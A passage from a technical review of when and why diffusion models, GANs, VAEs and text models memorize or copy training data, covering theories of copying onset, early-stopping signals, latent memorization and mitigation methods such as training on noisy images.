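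The paper reports that held-out loss falls and then rises as networks grow, with no second descent. The apparent contradiction with Urfin and colleagues arises because the linear analysis averages over unlimited noise draws, which moves the peak in the loss to infinite network size. In U-Nets trained to convergence on part of CIFAR-10, adding features likewise took the samples from poor to good and then to copies of the training data. With early stopping, the held-out loss no longer rose with the number of features.

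### Steps too large to settle

A network large enough to represent the empirical score may still fail to learn it if the learning rate is too high. On a loss ½λ(a − a*)² with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to a* by |1 − ηλ|, so the distance grows if λ is greater than 2/η. With η = 0.1, training can settle at a minimum with curvature below 20, but at curvature 30 each step overshoots the minimum and doubles the distance to it.

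The empirical score lies at a sharply curved minimum because it is such a jagged function at low noise. For the training points −1 and +1 with σ = 0.1, its slope is −100 at either point and +9,900 halfway between them. *Taking a Big Step* proves that a network whose output changes slope this abruptly must have a sharply curved loss. The proof covers data on a line and a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let Δ be the smallest gap between neighbouring training points. For small enough σ, if the learning rate, scaled for network width, exceeds roughly

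4,096 σ²/(n²Δ),

then SGD cannot settle stably at a minimum arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

With the paper's suggested limit on the size of the weights, the guaranteed minimum distance between the network's score and the empirical score is proportional to σ²⁰, so halving the noise reduces it by a factor of about a million. The theorem rules out a perfect copy of the empirical score, but a network could satisfy it and still copy its data in practice.

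The experiments show a larger effect than the theorem guarantees. With ten training points in a plane, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.05 generated points close to the training data, while the output of one trained at a rate of 2 resembled a Gaussian fitted to those points. The Gaussian is expected because a strict limit on changes of slope leaves only linear scores, and the best linear score generates that Gaussian. The number of epochs was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a greater distance covered in training does not alone explain why the low-rate networks copied.

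The theorem also doesn't explain why τ_mem would grow with n. If n points lie at random on an interval of length a, the smallest gap is about a/n², and the formula no longer depends on n. Marion and Wu add that the stability argument describes the solution at the end of training, not the path towards it. In their runs, higher learning rates made copying start after fewer steps. They used Adam, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply, but the result shows that a usable learning rate need not prevent copying.

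The step-size account could still explain a change during training if the learning rate changes. Many training schedules lower it towards the end, which would make sharper minima stable. If large steps had kept a model away from the empirical score, the model should then begin to approach it.

### Networks that see images in patches

Capacity and step size limit how closely a network can approach the empirical score, but architecture better explains what the network learns instead. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023) examined how convolutional networks remove noise. A denoiser that uses only the covariance of the data shrinks every noisy image along the same fixed directions. The trained networks also shrank images, but along directions that varied with the image. These directions were wave-like patterns that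 followed the image's contours and filled its smooth regions.

These patterns suit photographs, in which brightness mostly changes gradually between sharp edges. The networks also used them on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, which suggests that the preference comes partly from the network. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of this preference in convolutional U-Nets. Transformers did not appear to share it.

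Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from locality and equivariance, two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output, because the network uses the same weights at every position. A network with both properties can't represent the empirical score, because it can't compare the whole noisy image with whole training images.

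The best such a network can do follows from the same reasoning as for the empirical denoiser. Let x(j) be the noisy patch around pixel j, and yᵢ(k) the patch around pixel k in training image i. Ignoring the image borders, the output at pixel j is

D_j(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ yᵢₖ, with wᵢₖ proportional to exp(−‖x(j) − yᵢ(k)‖²/2σ²)

where yᵢₖ is the value of pixel k in training image i and the weights sum to one. Each pixel is a weighted average of training pixels whose surroundings match its own. Different parts of the output can draw on different training images, so the result is a mosaic.

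In the smallest case, the training set has two images of four pixels, one all black and one all white, and each patch is a single pixel. The denoiser pushes each pixel to black or white independently, so it can produce 16 images, two of which are copies of training images.

Kamb and Ganguli predicted the output of trained convolutional networks using only the training images and one quantity set for each noise level. The median r², the share of variation that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image collections. This is much more specific than predicting whether a model will copy. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to data made of discrete symbols and shows how much locality reduces the problem. Black-and-white images of 6 by 6 pixels have about 69 billion possible patterns, but patches of 3 by 3 have only 512. A modest training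 set can therefore include most of the possible patches but almost none of the possible images.

A network strictly limited by these constraints would produce mosaics however long it trained. The U-Nets in the long training runs eventually copied whole images, so they can't be strictly limited in this way. Those of Urfin and colleagues, for example, contain attention layers that combine information from distant parts of an image. In such networks, locality can only be a tendency that training later overcomes. This would fit the faces that Favero and colleagues saw before τ_mem, which had coherent parts that did not match each other. One could test this explanation by measuring how well the patch formula predicts a network's output at each checkpoint. The fit should be best inside the generalization window and get worse as copying begins.

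Transformers are a problem for any explanation based on convolution. Diffusion transformers lack convolution's built-in spatial preference, yet they match or surpass U-Nets (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues compared trained models with the empirical denoiser and found that a variety of architectures share a similar tendency to denoise locally. They suggest that networks do this because it comes close to minimizing the training loss for most inputs. If so, the tendency comes largely from images and the loss, and a transformer can learn it in training.

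### Telling the limits apart

The explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. Architecture and size determine which functions a network can represent, the learning rate affects which of those functions training can settle on, and the slow directions of the loss determine how long training takes to reach it. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) derives the boundary between generalizing and copying for one broad class of models, but reports no known theory that does so for arbitrary architectures and data.

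Experiments that change a setting from the first step can't easily separate these limits, because size and learning rate also alter the speed of training. A cleaner test would train one model until its samples are good and new, save it, and continue from that checkpoint in several ways:

| Change at the checkpoint | What it would mean if only this run began to copy |
|---|---|
| None, but train much longer | Training time was the limit |
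| Lower the learning rate | Large steps kept the model away from the empirical score |
| Add hidden units without changing the output | The network was too small |
| Add layers that connect distant parts of the image, again without changing the output | Locality prevented copying |

All the runs need to last well beyond the τ_mem predicted from smaller training sets, since otherwise a run may produce no copies only because it was too short. The last two changes also need to be compared with each other, because new layers add parameters as well as connections.

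In the small-data runs of Favero and colleagues and of Bonnaire and colleagues, training for longer was enough to produce copies, so the limit was training time. A better candidate for the full test is Bonnaire and colleagues' network of 4 million parameters trained on 32,768 faces. Its training and held-out losses were still close together after 11 million steps. If the losses separated in a wider version but stayed close in an unchanged copy trained for just as long, limited capacity would be the likely reason that the original network had not begun to memorize.

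## Does early stopping prevent copying?

Early stopping usually prevents a model from copying whole images. In most small-data runs, copy tests detect almost no copies until the held-out loss has passed its minimum, so a developer who stops at that minimum gets samples that count as new. But a model can depend on its particular training images without reproducing any of them, and this dependence starts before the held-out loss is lowest. A model may also copy some images much earlier than the average onset.

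### Face models that drift apart

In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces. They followed the set-up of Bonnaire and colleagues, with small grey images and a U-Net, but used the Adam optimizer. Each run lasted 5,000 epochs, or about 10,000 steps. At each checkpoint, every model generated 512 faces from the same random numbers, and the researchers compared the results across all 105 pairs of models.

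The models' outputs were most similar at about epoch 620, when nearly all the generated faces looked identical across models. The held-out loss kept falling until about epoch 1,333. By then, some faces differed visibly between models and had taken on features of the closest photograph in the model's own training set. The usual copy test, d₁ / d₂ < 1/3, barely detected this change, and the average copy rate stayed below one in a thousand at every checkpoint.

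Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the phase between these two epochs biased generalization. In this phase, the held-out loss still improves, but the samples become unusually close to the training examples.

The denoisers showed the same drift. Early in training, the distance between two models' outputs for the same noisy photograph did not depend on whether the photograph came from one model's training set or from neither. After the point where the models agreed most closely, the distances for training photographs and new ones began to differ, and the difference was clear by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum.

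Favero and colleagues found that their two CelebA models agreed until τ_mem, which they placed where the training and held-out losses separate. This seems to contradict this result, but the held-out loss can keep falling for some time after the losses separate. Models could therefore start to disagree at the separation, well before the held-out loss reaches its minimum. If so, both findings are right, and stopping when the losses separate is safer than stopping at the held-out minimum. Plotting both losses alongside the disagreement between models would test this.

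The experiments also differ in size. Favero and colleagues compared one pair of models, each trained on 2,048 faces. Runs varied a good deal in the newer experiment, so a single pair might not show exactly when the drift begins.

### Sequences with a known exact answer

Nobody knows the exact denoiser for photographs, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the study with an artificial grammar. Each sequence has 16 symbols from an alphabet of six and is generated as a tree, starting from a root and applying four levels of rules. Every symbol has four possible replacements, with unequal probabilities. An algorithm called belief propagation computes the exact best guess for any noisy sequence by passing probabilities along the tree. The researchers trained transformers on 5,000, 12,000 or 70,000 sequences.

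One test measured the distance from each of 50,000 generated sequences to its nearest neighbour, the training sequence that matched it in the most positions. It did the same for 50,000 new sequences drawn from the grammar, as a baseline for how much resemblance arises by chance. The KL divergence between the two sets of distances measures the bias. With 12,000 training sequences, the divergence fell, reached its minimum well before the held-out loss did, and then rose as the generated sequences moved too close to the training data. The rise began at about the same epoch that models trained on separate sequences began to disagree.

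In another test, the researchers added noise to a real sequence, had the model remove it, and counted how many symbols returned to their original values. They then divided this count by the exact denoiser's count. At the checkpoint with the least nearest-neighbour bias, the ratio was the same for training sequences and new ones. At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, the model restored training sequences better than new ones. Both ratios had also moved closer to 1, so the model had improved on new sequences while becoming biased towards its training sequences.

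### How held-out loss and bias can improve together

The loss in these experiments is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct symbol. Write the correct symbol as a list y, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Let D be the model's probabilities and D* the exact ones. Then the loss splits into two terms:

−y · log D = −D* · log D − (y − D*) · log D

The first term measures how closely the model matches the exact denoiser, D*. The second term, the excess, averages to zero on new data because D* is by definition the average of y given the noisy input. On training data, the excess can become negative because the model can learn which answer belongs to which training sequence.

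Suppose a position can hold only A or B, and the exact probability of A is 70%. A biased model gives A a probability of 80% when the noisy input comes from a training sequence with A, and 60% when it comes from one with B. On new inputs, the model gives each of these two probabilities as often as it does on training inputs, but which one it gives doesn't depend on the correct symbol.

| Probability the model gives to A | Held-out loss | Excess on training data | Training loss |
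|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always 70% (exact) | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 80% or 60%, depending on the input | 0.637 | −0.206 | 0.431 |

A model that moves from the first row to the third lowers its held-out loss from 0.693 to 0.637, even though it has begun to treat its training sequences differently from new ones. In the trained transformers, the excess on training data started to fall markedly during biased generalization, while agreement with the exact denoiser was still improving. The held-out loss stops falling only when the harm from depending on the training sequences outweighs the benefit of what the model is still learning about the grammar.

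### Why the bias starts early

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trace the bias to learning in stages, from short-range rules to long-range ones. Models trained on different sets learn the same rule as long as each set has enough examples to determine it. Eventually they reach a level whose rules the data cannot fully determine, and each model learns an approximation based on its own examples. This approximation still predicts new sequences better than ignoring the level would, so the held-out loss falls, but it differs from one training set to another.

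To test this, the researchers built versions of the exact denoiser that ignore the longest-range correlations. With 12,000 training sequences, the model came closest to the version lacking one level, and the bias appeared after that point. With 5,000, the best match lacked two levels, and the biased phase was longer. With 70,000, the model approached the full denoiser, and the bias was negligible. More data thus reduces the bias and delays copying.

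The effect doesn't require a neural network. In a training-free example, Garnier-Brun and colleagues generate a sequence by picking a training sequence at random and changing some of its symbols. Each correct symbol has weight 1 and each of the five others has weight e^(−ε), so a symbol stays the same with probability

1 / (1 + 5e^(−ε))

At ε = 0, the output is uniformly random, and as ε grows, it becomes a copy of the chosen training sequence. At ε = 3, a sample shares about 13 of its 16 symbols with that sequence. When the researchers raised ε in steps, the held-out loss reached its minimum at a point where the samples were already much too close to the training data. Concentrating probability near known examples helps predict new ones, even when it makes samples too similar to the known examples.

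*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis et al., 2025) gives another reason why good predictions may depend on individual examples, adapting an argument that Feldman made about classifiers in 2020. A population of images may include many rare kinds, each making up about 1/n of the total, so that many kinds appear exactly once in a training set of n images. A model that fits the only example of such a kind will probably do better on other images of that kind.

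The argument applies mainly at low noise. Heavy noise blurs different kinds of image together, so few kinds remain rare and fitting single examples helps little.

### Training images inside models that do not copy

A model can also store training images that ordinary sampling doesn't reveal. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) looks for basins, which are regions of noisy images from which denoising leads back to the same clean image. The paper measures whether the scores point inwards on a small sphere around an image, and how much noise can be added to the image before denoising fails to recover it.

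On CelebA and CIFAR-10, basins formed around training images before any copies appeared among the samples, a state Verma and colleagues call latent memorization. The basins distinguished training images from held-out ones, and the time they took to form grew in proportion to n, as τ_mem does. Latent memorization fits the theory that gradient descent starts learning the sample-specific part of the score at the first step.

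Cyclic denoising adds a moderate amount of noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and repeats. It recovered training images from checkpoints whose ordinary samples included no copies. At one CelebA checkpoint, 500 cycles raised the share of copies from 0.1% to more than 30%.

A theorem explains why repeated cycles stay at a training image once they reach it, at least for a model that has learned the empirical score exactly. With two training points a distance d apart and noise of standard deviation σ, a cycle that starts at one of them returns to it with probability at least

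1 − ½ exp(−d² / 8σ²)

For the points −1 and +1 with σ = 0.3, the chance of returning to the same training example after one cycle is at least 0.998, so the chance of returning every time for 100 cycles is at least 82%. With σ = 1, the bound for a single cycle is only 0.70. Enough noise lets the process jump to another training example.

The theorem does not cover a model inside the generalization window, where the model is still far from the empirical score, so the evidence there comes from the experiments. The images that cycling settles on also need to be compared with the training set, because early in training they often match no training example.

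Early stopping can therefore keep copies out of ordinary output without removing the training images from the model. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then run cyclic denoising.

### Images that a model copies sooner

A single τ_mem describes the whole training set, but copying can begin at very different times for different images, most clearly when some are duplicated. An image that occurs k times among the n training images has k times the usual weight in the empirical score. In the kernel theory of Favero and colleagues, the average eigenvalue for the pull towards that image is also k times as large, so the bound on its learning time falls from n/σ^ν to n/(kσ^ν).

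Suppose a model copies ordinary images after 300n steps, where n is the number of training images, as in the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues. With a million images, copying would take 300 million steps. If one image occurs 1,000 times in the training set, the model could copy it after 300,000 steps. This is a theoretical estimate, not a measurement, but it explains how a model could copy a few images long before copying is visible in its average losses.

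Carlini and colleagues showed that copying is a practical risk in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). The models they tested included Imagen, a large text-to-image system. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that Imagen sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, even though reports of its training showed no overfitting. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), Sule, Yu and colleagues note that earlier work attributes the copying of particular images to duplicates in the training data. The model that copied heavily in *From Modes to Memories* had also trained on many duplicates.

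Removing duplicates would not make copying begin at the same time for every training example, since the models in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* copied typical strings first. Verma and colleagues cite Merger and Goldt (2026) for what looks like the opposite pattern, in which models memorize isolated examples in sparse regions first. The two results define rarity differently, and it is unclear which better predicts the order in which models memorize photographs.

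Sule and colleagues propose defining memorization of a single image by training the model once with the image and once without it, then comparing the log-probabilities that the two versions give it. A large difference means that the model is likely to generate the image only because it trained on it. This definition doesn't depend on a distance threshold, but applying it directly would require retraining the model for every image tested.

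For a finished text-to-image model, testing individual prompts may be easier. Verma and colleagues used cyclic denoising, then compared the scores that Stable Diffusion 1.4 computes with and without a prompt. The comparison detected 86.6% of prompts known to trigger memorized images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping usually ends training when the held-out loss reaches its minimum, but this can be too late to prevent copying, and in some runs the loss never stops falling. Sule and colleagues trained models on subsets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures. The held-out loss fell throughout training for every subset, yet the copy rate reached 100% after about a million steps in every run except the one with 4,096 pictures.

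This result is surprising because a model that reaches the empirical score should do badly on new images at low noise. One possible explanation is that the loss averages over noise levels, so improvement at high noise can hide deterioration at low noise. Plotting the loss for each noise level would show whether this happened.

As an alternative, Sule and colleagues measure how sharply the denoising loss curves when one changes the clean image. For an image x with loss ℓ(x), the curvature is the sum of the squares of all second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the pixels. They average it separately over training and held-out images and propose stopping when

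|training curvature − held-out curvature| / training curvature

exceeds a chosen threshold. On CelebA, the two curvatures separated at about the step where the copy rate began to accelerate. On ImageNet, this relative difference peaked at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already memorizing. Waiting for the peak would therefore be too late, and a developer would need to set a lower threshold in advance. The curvature at a single image also failed to predict how often the model copied that image.

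A developer could instead fix the stopping time in advance. Since τ_mem grows linearly with n, they could measure it on small subsets and scale it up. This is safe only within one training set-up. With 10,240 grey CelebA faces, Sule and colleagues saw memorization set in at about 100,000 steps, whereas scaling from Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments gives about three million. The developer could also scale the time at which basins form, which is earlier and also proportional to n. Neither method prevents copying of heavily duplicated images, because the time at which the model starts to memorize an image depends on how often it occurs in the data.

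#### What the internal features reveal

Other signals come from the network's features, the numbers it computes in its middle layers. Researchers can test how useful these features are by training a linear classifier to predict an image's class from them. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test at many noise levels. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate noise level in models that generalized, but in models that memorized, it was highest at the lowest noise level and declined steadily as noise increased.

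Their theory explains the intermediate peak with a simple model of the data. Each class has its own main directions, along which images vary with variance 1, and weaker variation δ² in the directions of the other classes. Once the ideal denoiser has identified the class, it keeps a fraction

- 1/(1 + σ²) of the class-specific part,
- δ²/(δ² + σ²) of the other detail.

With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, these fractions are 92% and 31%. A moderate amount of noise therefore makes the denoiser suppress irrelevant detail while keeping most of what identifies the class. With much more noise, it can no longer identify the image's class. The theory does not cover models that memorize, so the loss of the peak in those models is an experimental finding.

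With 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, FID fell early in training and then rose as the model began to memorize. The best classification accuracy across noise levels rose and then fell. Early in training, samples looked new and accuracy peaked at intermediate noise. After twice as much training as at the last clear peak, samples increasingly resembled training images, and the peak was giving way to a steady decline as noise increased. Measuring this signal requires class labels but no generated images.

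Li, Jia and colleagues removed the need for labels with the invariant contamination ratio, or ICR. They take each training image, make altered versions by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, and add noise. The average of an image's features over these versions is the invariant part, and each version's deviation from the average is the residual. Let Σ_s be the covariance of the invariant part across images, Σ_ξ the covariance of the residuals, and d the number of features. Then

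ICR = 1 / (1 + Tr(Σ_ξ⁻¹ Σ_s)/d)

The trace divided by d is the average ratio of invariant to residual variance over suitably chosen directions. If there are two such directions with ratios of 9 and 1, the average is 5 and ICR is 1/6. A low ICR means the features mostly reflect what stays the same when the image is altered. Two altered versions of each image are enough to estimate ICR.

In three experiments with limited data, ICR fell and then rose:

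- a model trained on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images,
- a model trained on 10,000 ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels,
- a transformer trained on 20,000 ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

In each case, the copy rate was close to zero when ICR was lowest and rose only afterwards. With the 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ICR was lowest after about 700 passes through the data. When Li, Jia and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet instead, ICR and FID both fell throughout training.

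The invariant and residual parts of the features explain the difference. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the invariant variance kept growing during training. With 4,096, it levelled off while the residual variance kept growing. ICR changed similarly during training across layers and for most sets of alterations, but it became unstable when cropping was the only alteration.

ICR needs no held-out images, and its minimum comes before copies appear, but the evidence doesn't show whether it also comes before biased generalization. Li, Jia and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, more residual variance raises both ICR and the lowest achievable denoising loss. If ICR follows the held-out loss in real networks too, then, like the loss, it may reach its minimum after the bias has begun. Computing ICR for models trained on separate sets of faces would show whether it does.

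A different kind of signal indicates whether a given model copies its training data, but does not locate the best checkpoint. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) uses the learned score to calculate the rate of change of the free energy, a quantity from physics. In its experiments, models for which this rate stayed finite produced no memorized samples. Adding this criterion to the training loss reduced memorization.

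### Training on noisy images instead

With very few training images, copying can begin before the samples are good, so no stopping point gives good samples without copying. Shah and colleagues change the training data instead. For each image, they make one fixed noisy version, yₙ, by adding noise of standard deviation σₙ. The network trains on the clean images as usual at noise levels below σₙ, but at higher levels it trains only on the noisy versions, with further noise added.

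The network still has to estimate the clean image at those higher levels. The formula for the score makes this possible. If D is the best estimate of the clean image given the noisier image x, then the best estimate of the partly noisy one is

(1 − σₙ²/σ²) D(x; σ) + (σₙ²/σ²) x

for noise that is simply added to the image. Training compares this expression with yₙ, so the network learns D without seeing the clean image at high noise. In ordinary training, it sees each image under many independent noise patterns, which together reveal the original. With a single fixed noisy version, some uncertainty about the original always remains.

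Shah and colleagues tested the method on 300 photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset. They used DINOv2 to compare the features of each sample with those of its nearest training image. They interpreted a similarity above 0.85 as possible memorization, above 0.875 as at least partial memorization, and above 0.9 as an exact copy.

| Training on 300 faces | FID | Above 0.85 | Above 0.875 | Above 0.9 |
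|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.21 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 47.9% |
| Noisy images at high noise only | 15.05 | 49.7% | 40.0% | 29.9% |
| Partly masked images throughout | 23.40 | 53.7% | 41.4% | 30.3% |
| Noisy images throughout | 27.92 | 29.1% | 18.7% | 10.6% |

The new method lowered the rate of exact copies from 48% to 30% and slightly improved FID. Using noisy images at every noise level reduced copying further, but FID became much worse because the network was never trained on fine detail. With 1,000 faces, the new method cut exact copies from 34% to 8%. With 3,000, both methods produced less than 0.5% exact copies.

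In the experiment with 300 faces, σₙ values between 0.4 and 4 gave different trade-offs between FID and copying, while much lower or higher values reproduced the results of standard training. The method changes almost nothing if σₙ is very low, and if σₙ is very high, the network trains on clean images at most noise levels and can memorize them there.

Even at a well-chosen σₙ, the training objective still favors memorization. Shah and colleagues prove that perfect training at high noise would lead the sampler to one of the fixed noisy images. If the network had also learned the empirical score at low noise, the sampler would usually continue from there to the original photograph. With training points −1 and +1 and σₙ = 0.3, for example, the noisy version of +1 might be 1.2, which the empirical denoiser sends back to +1. They argue that the method works in practice because noise is hard to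 compress, which makes noisy images harder to memorize.

The method reduced copying only slightly by itself when captions were the main cause. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the method lowered the average similarity between samples and their nearest training images only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing technique aimed at captions lowered it to 0.208, and combining the two lowered it to 0.192. The researchers offer no privacy guarantee for any of these results.

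## GANs, variational autoencoders and text models

Other generative models also get worse when they train too long on too little data, but copying is not always the cause. A GAN's FID can fall and then rise, much as a diffusion model's can, even though its generator is far from reproducing the training set. Variational autoencoders can come to depend on individual training images while their held-out loss is still falling. Text models, especially those that generate text by diffusion, come closest to the pattern seen in image diffusion.

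### GANs: an overfitted discriminator

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images. The discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones and provides the gradients used to train the generator.

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN called StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. For every subset, they computed FID against the whole collection. FID fell at the same rate in every run at first, then levelled off and rose. The rise began sooner in runs with fewer images.

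The discriminator caused the rise in FID. It outputs a number for each image, and training raises that number for real images and lowers it for generated ones. The outputs for the two kinds of image overlapped early in training but later drifted apart, and FID began to rise at about the point where they no longer overlapped enough. Meanwhile, the outputs for held-out real photographs became more like those for generated images, because the discriminator was recognizing its training set. Its gradients came to depend on only a few features, so they no longer kept the generator from producing nonsensical images.

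One way to measure this overfitting is to compare the discriminator's average outputs on the three kinds of image:

r = (training − held-out) / (training − generated)

If the averages are 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, r is 3/4. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and a value of 1 means the discriminator rates held-out images as no more real, on average, than generated images.

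Karras and colleagues reduced the overfitting by randomly shifting, rotating, rescaling and recolouring both real and generated images before the discriminator saw them. The generator could then learn to produce rotated faces, so they skipped each change part of the time. If an image is turned with probability p, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal chance, the share of real photographs that reach the discriminator upright is 1 − 3p/4. At p = 0.8, 40% are upright and 20% point in each other direction, and the generator can match this mixture only by producing upright faces. At p = 1, all four directions are equally common, so the generator could match the mixture with faces in any of them.

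Their method adjusts p during training. It tracks the share of training images for which the discriminator's output is positive, so it doesn't need held-out images. It raises p when this share is above 80% and lowers p when it is below. The table shows results for small datasets, with the kernel Inception distance (KID) multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset | Training images | FID without and with augmentation | KID without and with augmentation |
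|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.3, 18.2 | 35.7, 2.4 |
| Breast tissue under a microscope | 1,944 | 97.7, 15.7 | 89.8, 2.9 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.1, 3.6 | 1.5, 0.7 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.4, 7.4 | 9.6, 1.2 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.5, 3.1 | 0.8, 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation and further tuning improved the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42. With 140,000 faces (the whole collection plus mirror images), augmentation made FID worse. A smaller discriminator didn't prevent overfitting and generally harmed the results. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still describes adaptive augmentation as a way to prevent discriminator overfitting.

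None of this shows directly whether the generator copies. In principle, GAN training also rewards copying, because only exact copies of training images could fool a discriminator that had memorized the whole training set. But the generator never receives a training image, and the gradients from an overfitted discriminator contain little information about what the training images look like.

FID rules out the most complete kind of copying, in which a generator copies every training image equally often. For the small datasets in the table, the training images were also the reference images, so such a generator would have had an FID close to zero. Without augmentation, the GAN trained on museum faces had an FID of 57. It may still have copied some images, but only a search through its samples could reveal that. GANs can copy, since some contestants in Bai and colleagues' competition built GANs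 that memorized on purpose.

When the training set is very small and the reference set is larger, FID also can't distinguish a good GAN from a model that copies its training data. Karras and colleagues simulated a generator that returns random training images. With 1,000 training faces, this simulated copier had the same FID against the full collection as their augmented GAN.

### Variational autoencoders: dependence on single examples

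A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns such a list back into an image. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to its training images. Unlike a GAN, a VAE therefore lets researchers estimate how probable any image is under the model.

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, used this to measure memorization one image at a time. Let P(x | S) be the probability that a model trained on the set S gives to image x, averaged over random starts. The memorization score of training image xᵢ is

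Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | all training images) − log P(xᵢ | all except xᵢ)

A score of 10 means including the image in training makes it about 22,000 times as probable. Sule and colleagues later proposed the same comparison for diffusion models.

Under the mixture of Gaussian bumps behind the empirical score, isolated examples get higher scores than examples with many close neighbours. If an example's only near neighbour is r bump widths away, removing the example divides the density at that point by roughly e^(r²/2), so its score is about r²/2, or 12.5 at r = 5. If 50 other examples lie at almost the same point, the score is about log(51/50), or 0.02.

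Retraining a model without each image in turn would take too much computation, so van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one of the parts. They did this for ten random splits. For each image, 90 models had trained on it and 10 had not, which is enough to estimate its score.

Van den Burg and Williams found high memorization scores even when the usual signs of overfitting were absent. On handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 0.0001, training and held-out losses stayed close throughout training, but one digit still had a score of about 80. Its log-probability was −178 when it was held out and −97 when it was in the training set, and −97 is about average for images of the same digit. With a learning rate of 0.001, the two losses eventually separated, but by then the highest scores were already large and the held-out loss had not begun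 to rise. They conclude that early stopping would not fully prevent this kind of memorization.

Some images with high scores are improbable under the model even after it has trained on them, but the results for celebrity faces show that many are not. Of the 5% of images with the highest scores, more than half had log-probabilities within the middle 90% of the whole set.

The size of a score is hard to interpret across datasets. The median on CIFAR-10 was 97, which is only about 0.03 for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values. A high score also doesn't show that the model generates copies. Van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between the scores and how close the VAE's samples came to each training image.

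The score measures how much a model depends on particular examples, as the tests for biased generalization do in diffusion models. In both VAEs and diffusion models, this dependence begins while the held-out loss still looks good. The VAE experiments do not show samples later becoming copies of the training data. Differential privacy guarantees that no single example can change the model's probabilities by more than a factor of e^ε, so it would keep every score at or below ε.

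### Masked diffusion on text

Diffusion models for text usually mask characters or words instead of adding Gaussian noise. During training, the model receives a text with a random share of its characters masked and predicts the missing ones. To generate text, it starts with every position masked and fills them in step by step.

In this kind of training, the predictor with the lowest training loss also copies its data. It finds all the training texts that match the visible characters and gives each possible value of a hidden character a probability equal to its frequency in those texts. If a sampler uses this predictor to reveal one character at a time, the visible part always matches at least one training text, so the finished text is a copy.

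Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on text8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, using between 64 and 1,024 sequences of 256 characters. The largest set had about 262,000 characters, so the model had roughly 600 parameters per character. At regular checkpoints, they generated 1,024 texts, compared each with its closest training text, and averaged the share of positions where the two matched. This measure needs no threshold for what counts as a copy, but it can't distinguish a few exact copies from many partial ones. It is also never zero, because unrelated texts match in some places by chance.

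Training and held-out loss fell together until the model began to produce exact or nearly exact copies, when the held-out loss suddenly rose. The time at which copying began grew in proportion to the number of sequences, as it does for images. The linear law therefore doesn't depend on Gaussian noise or on image data. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) reports the complementary case, in which a masked diffusion model trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 reproduced its training images, both when given heavily masked versions of them and when generating from scratch.

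### How many passes before held-out loss rises

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. For a long time, developers trained them for about one pass over their data. As new text has become scarcer, researchers have tested how many passes are useful.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 autoregressive models and found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text. They estimated that R passes over U tokens are worth about

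U + 15U (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

new tokens. Four passes are thus worth about 3.7U, 16 passes 10.5U, and any number of passes less than 16U. According to this formula, further repetition becomes useless but never harmful. In fact, the held-out loss of some models, such as those trained for 44 passes, rose partway through training.

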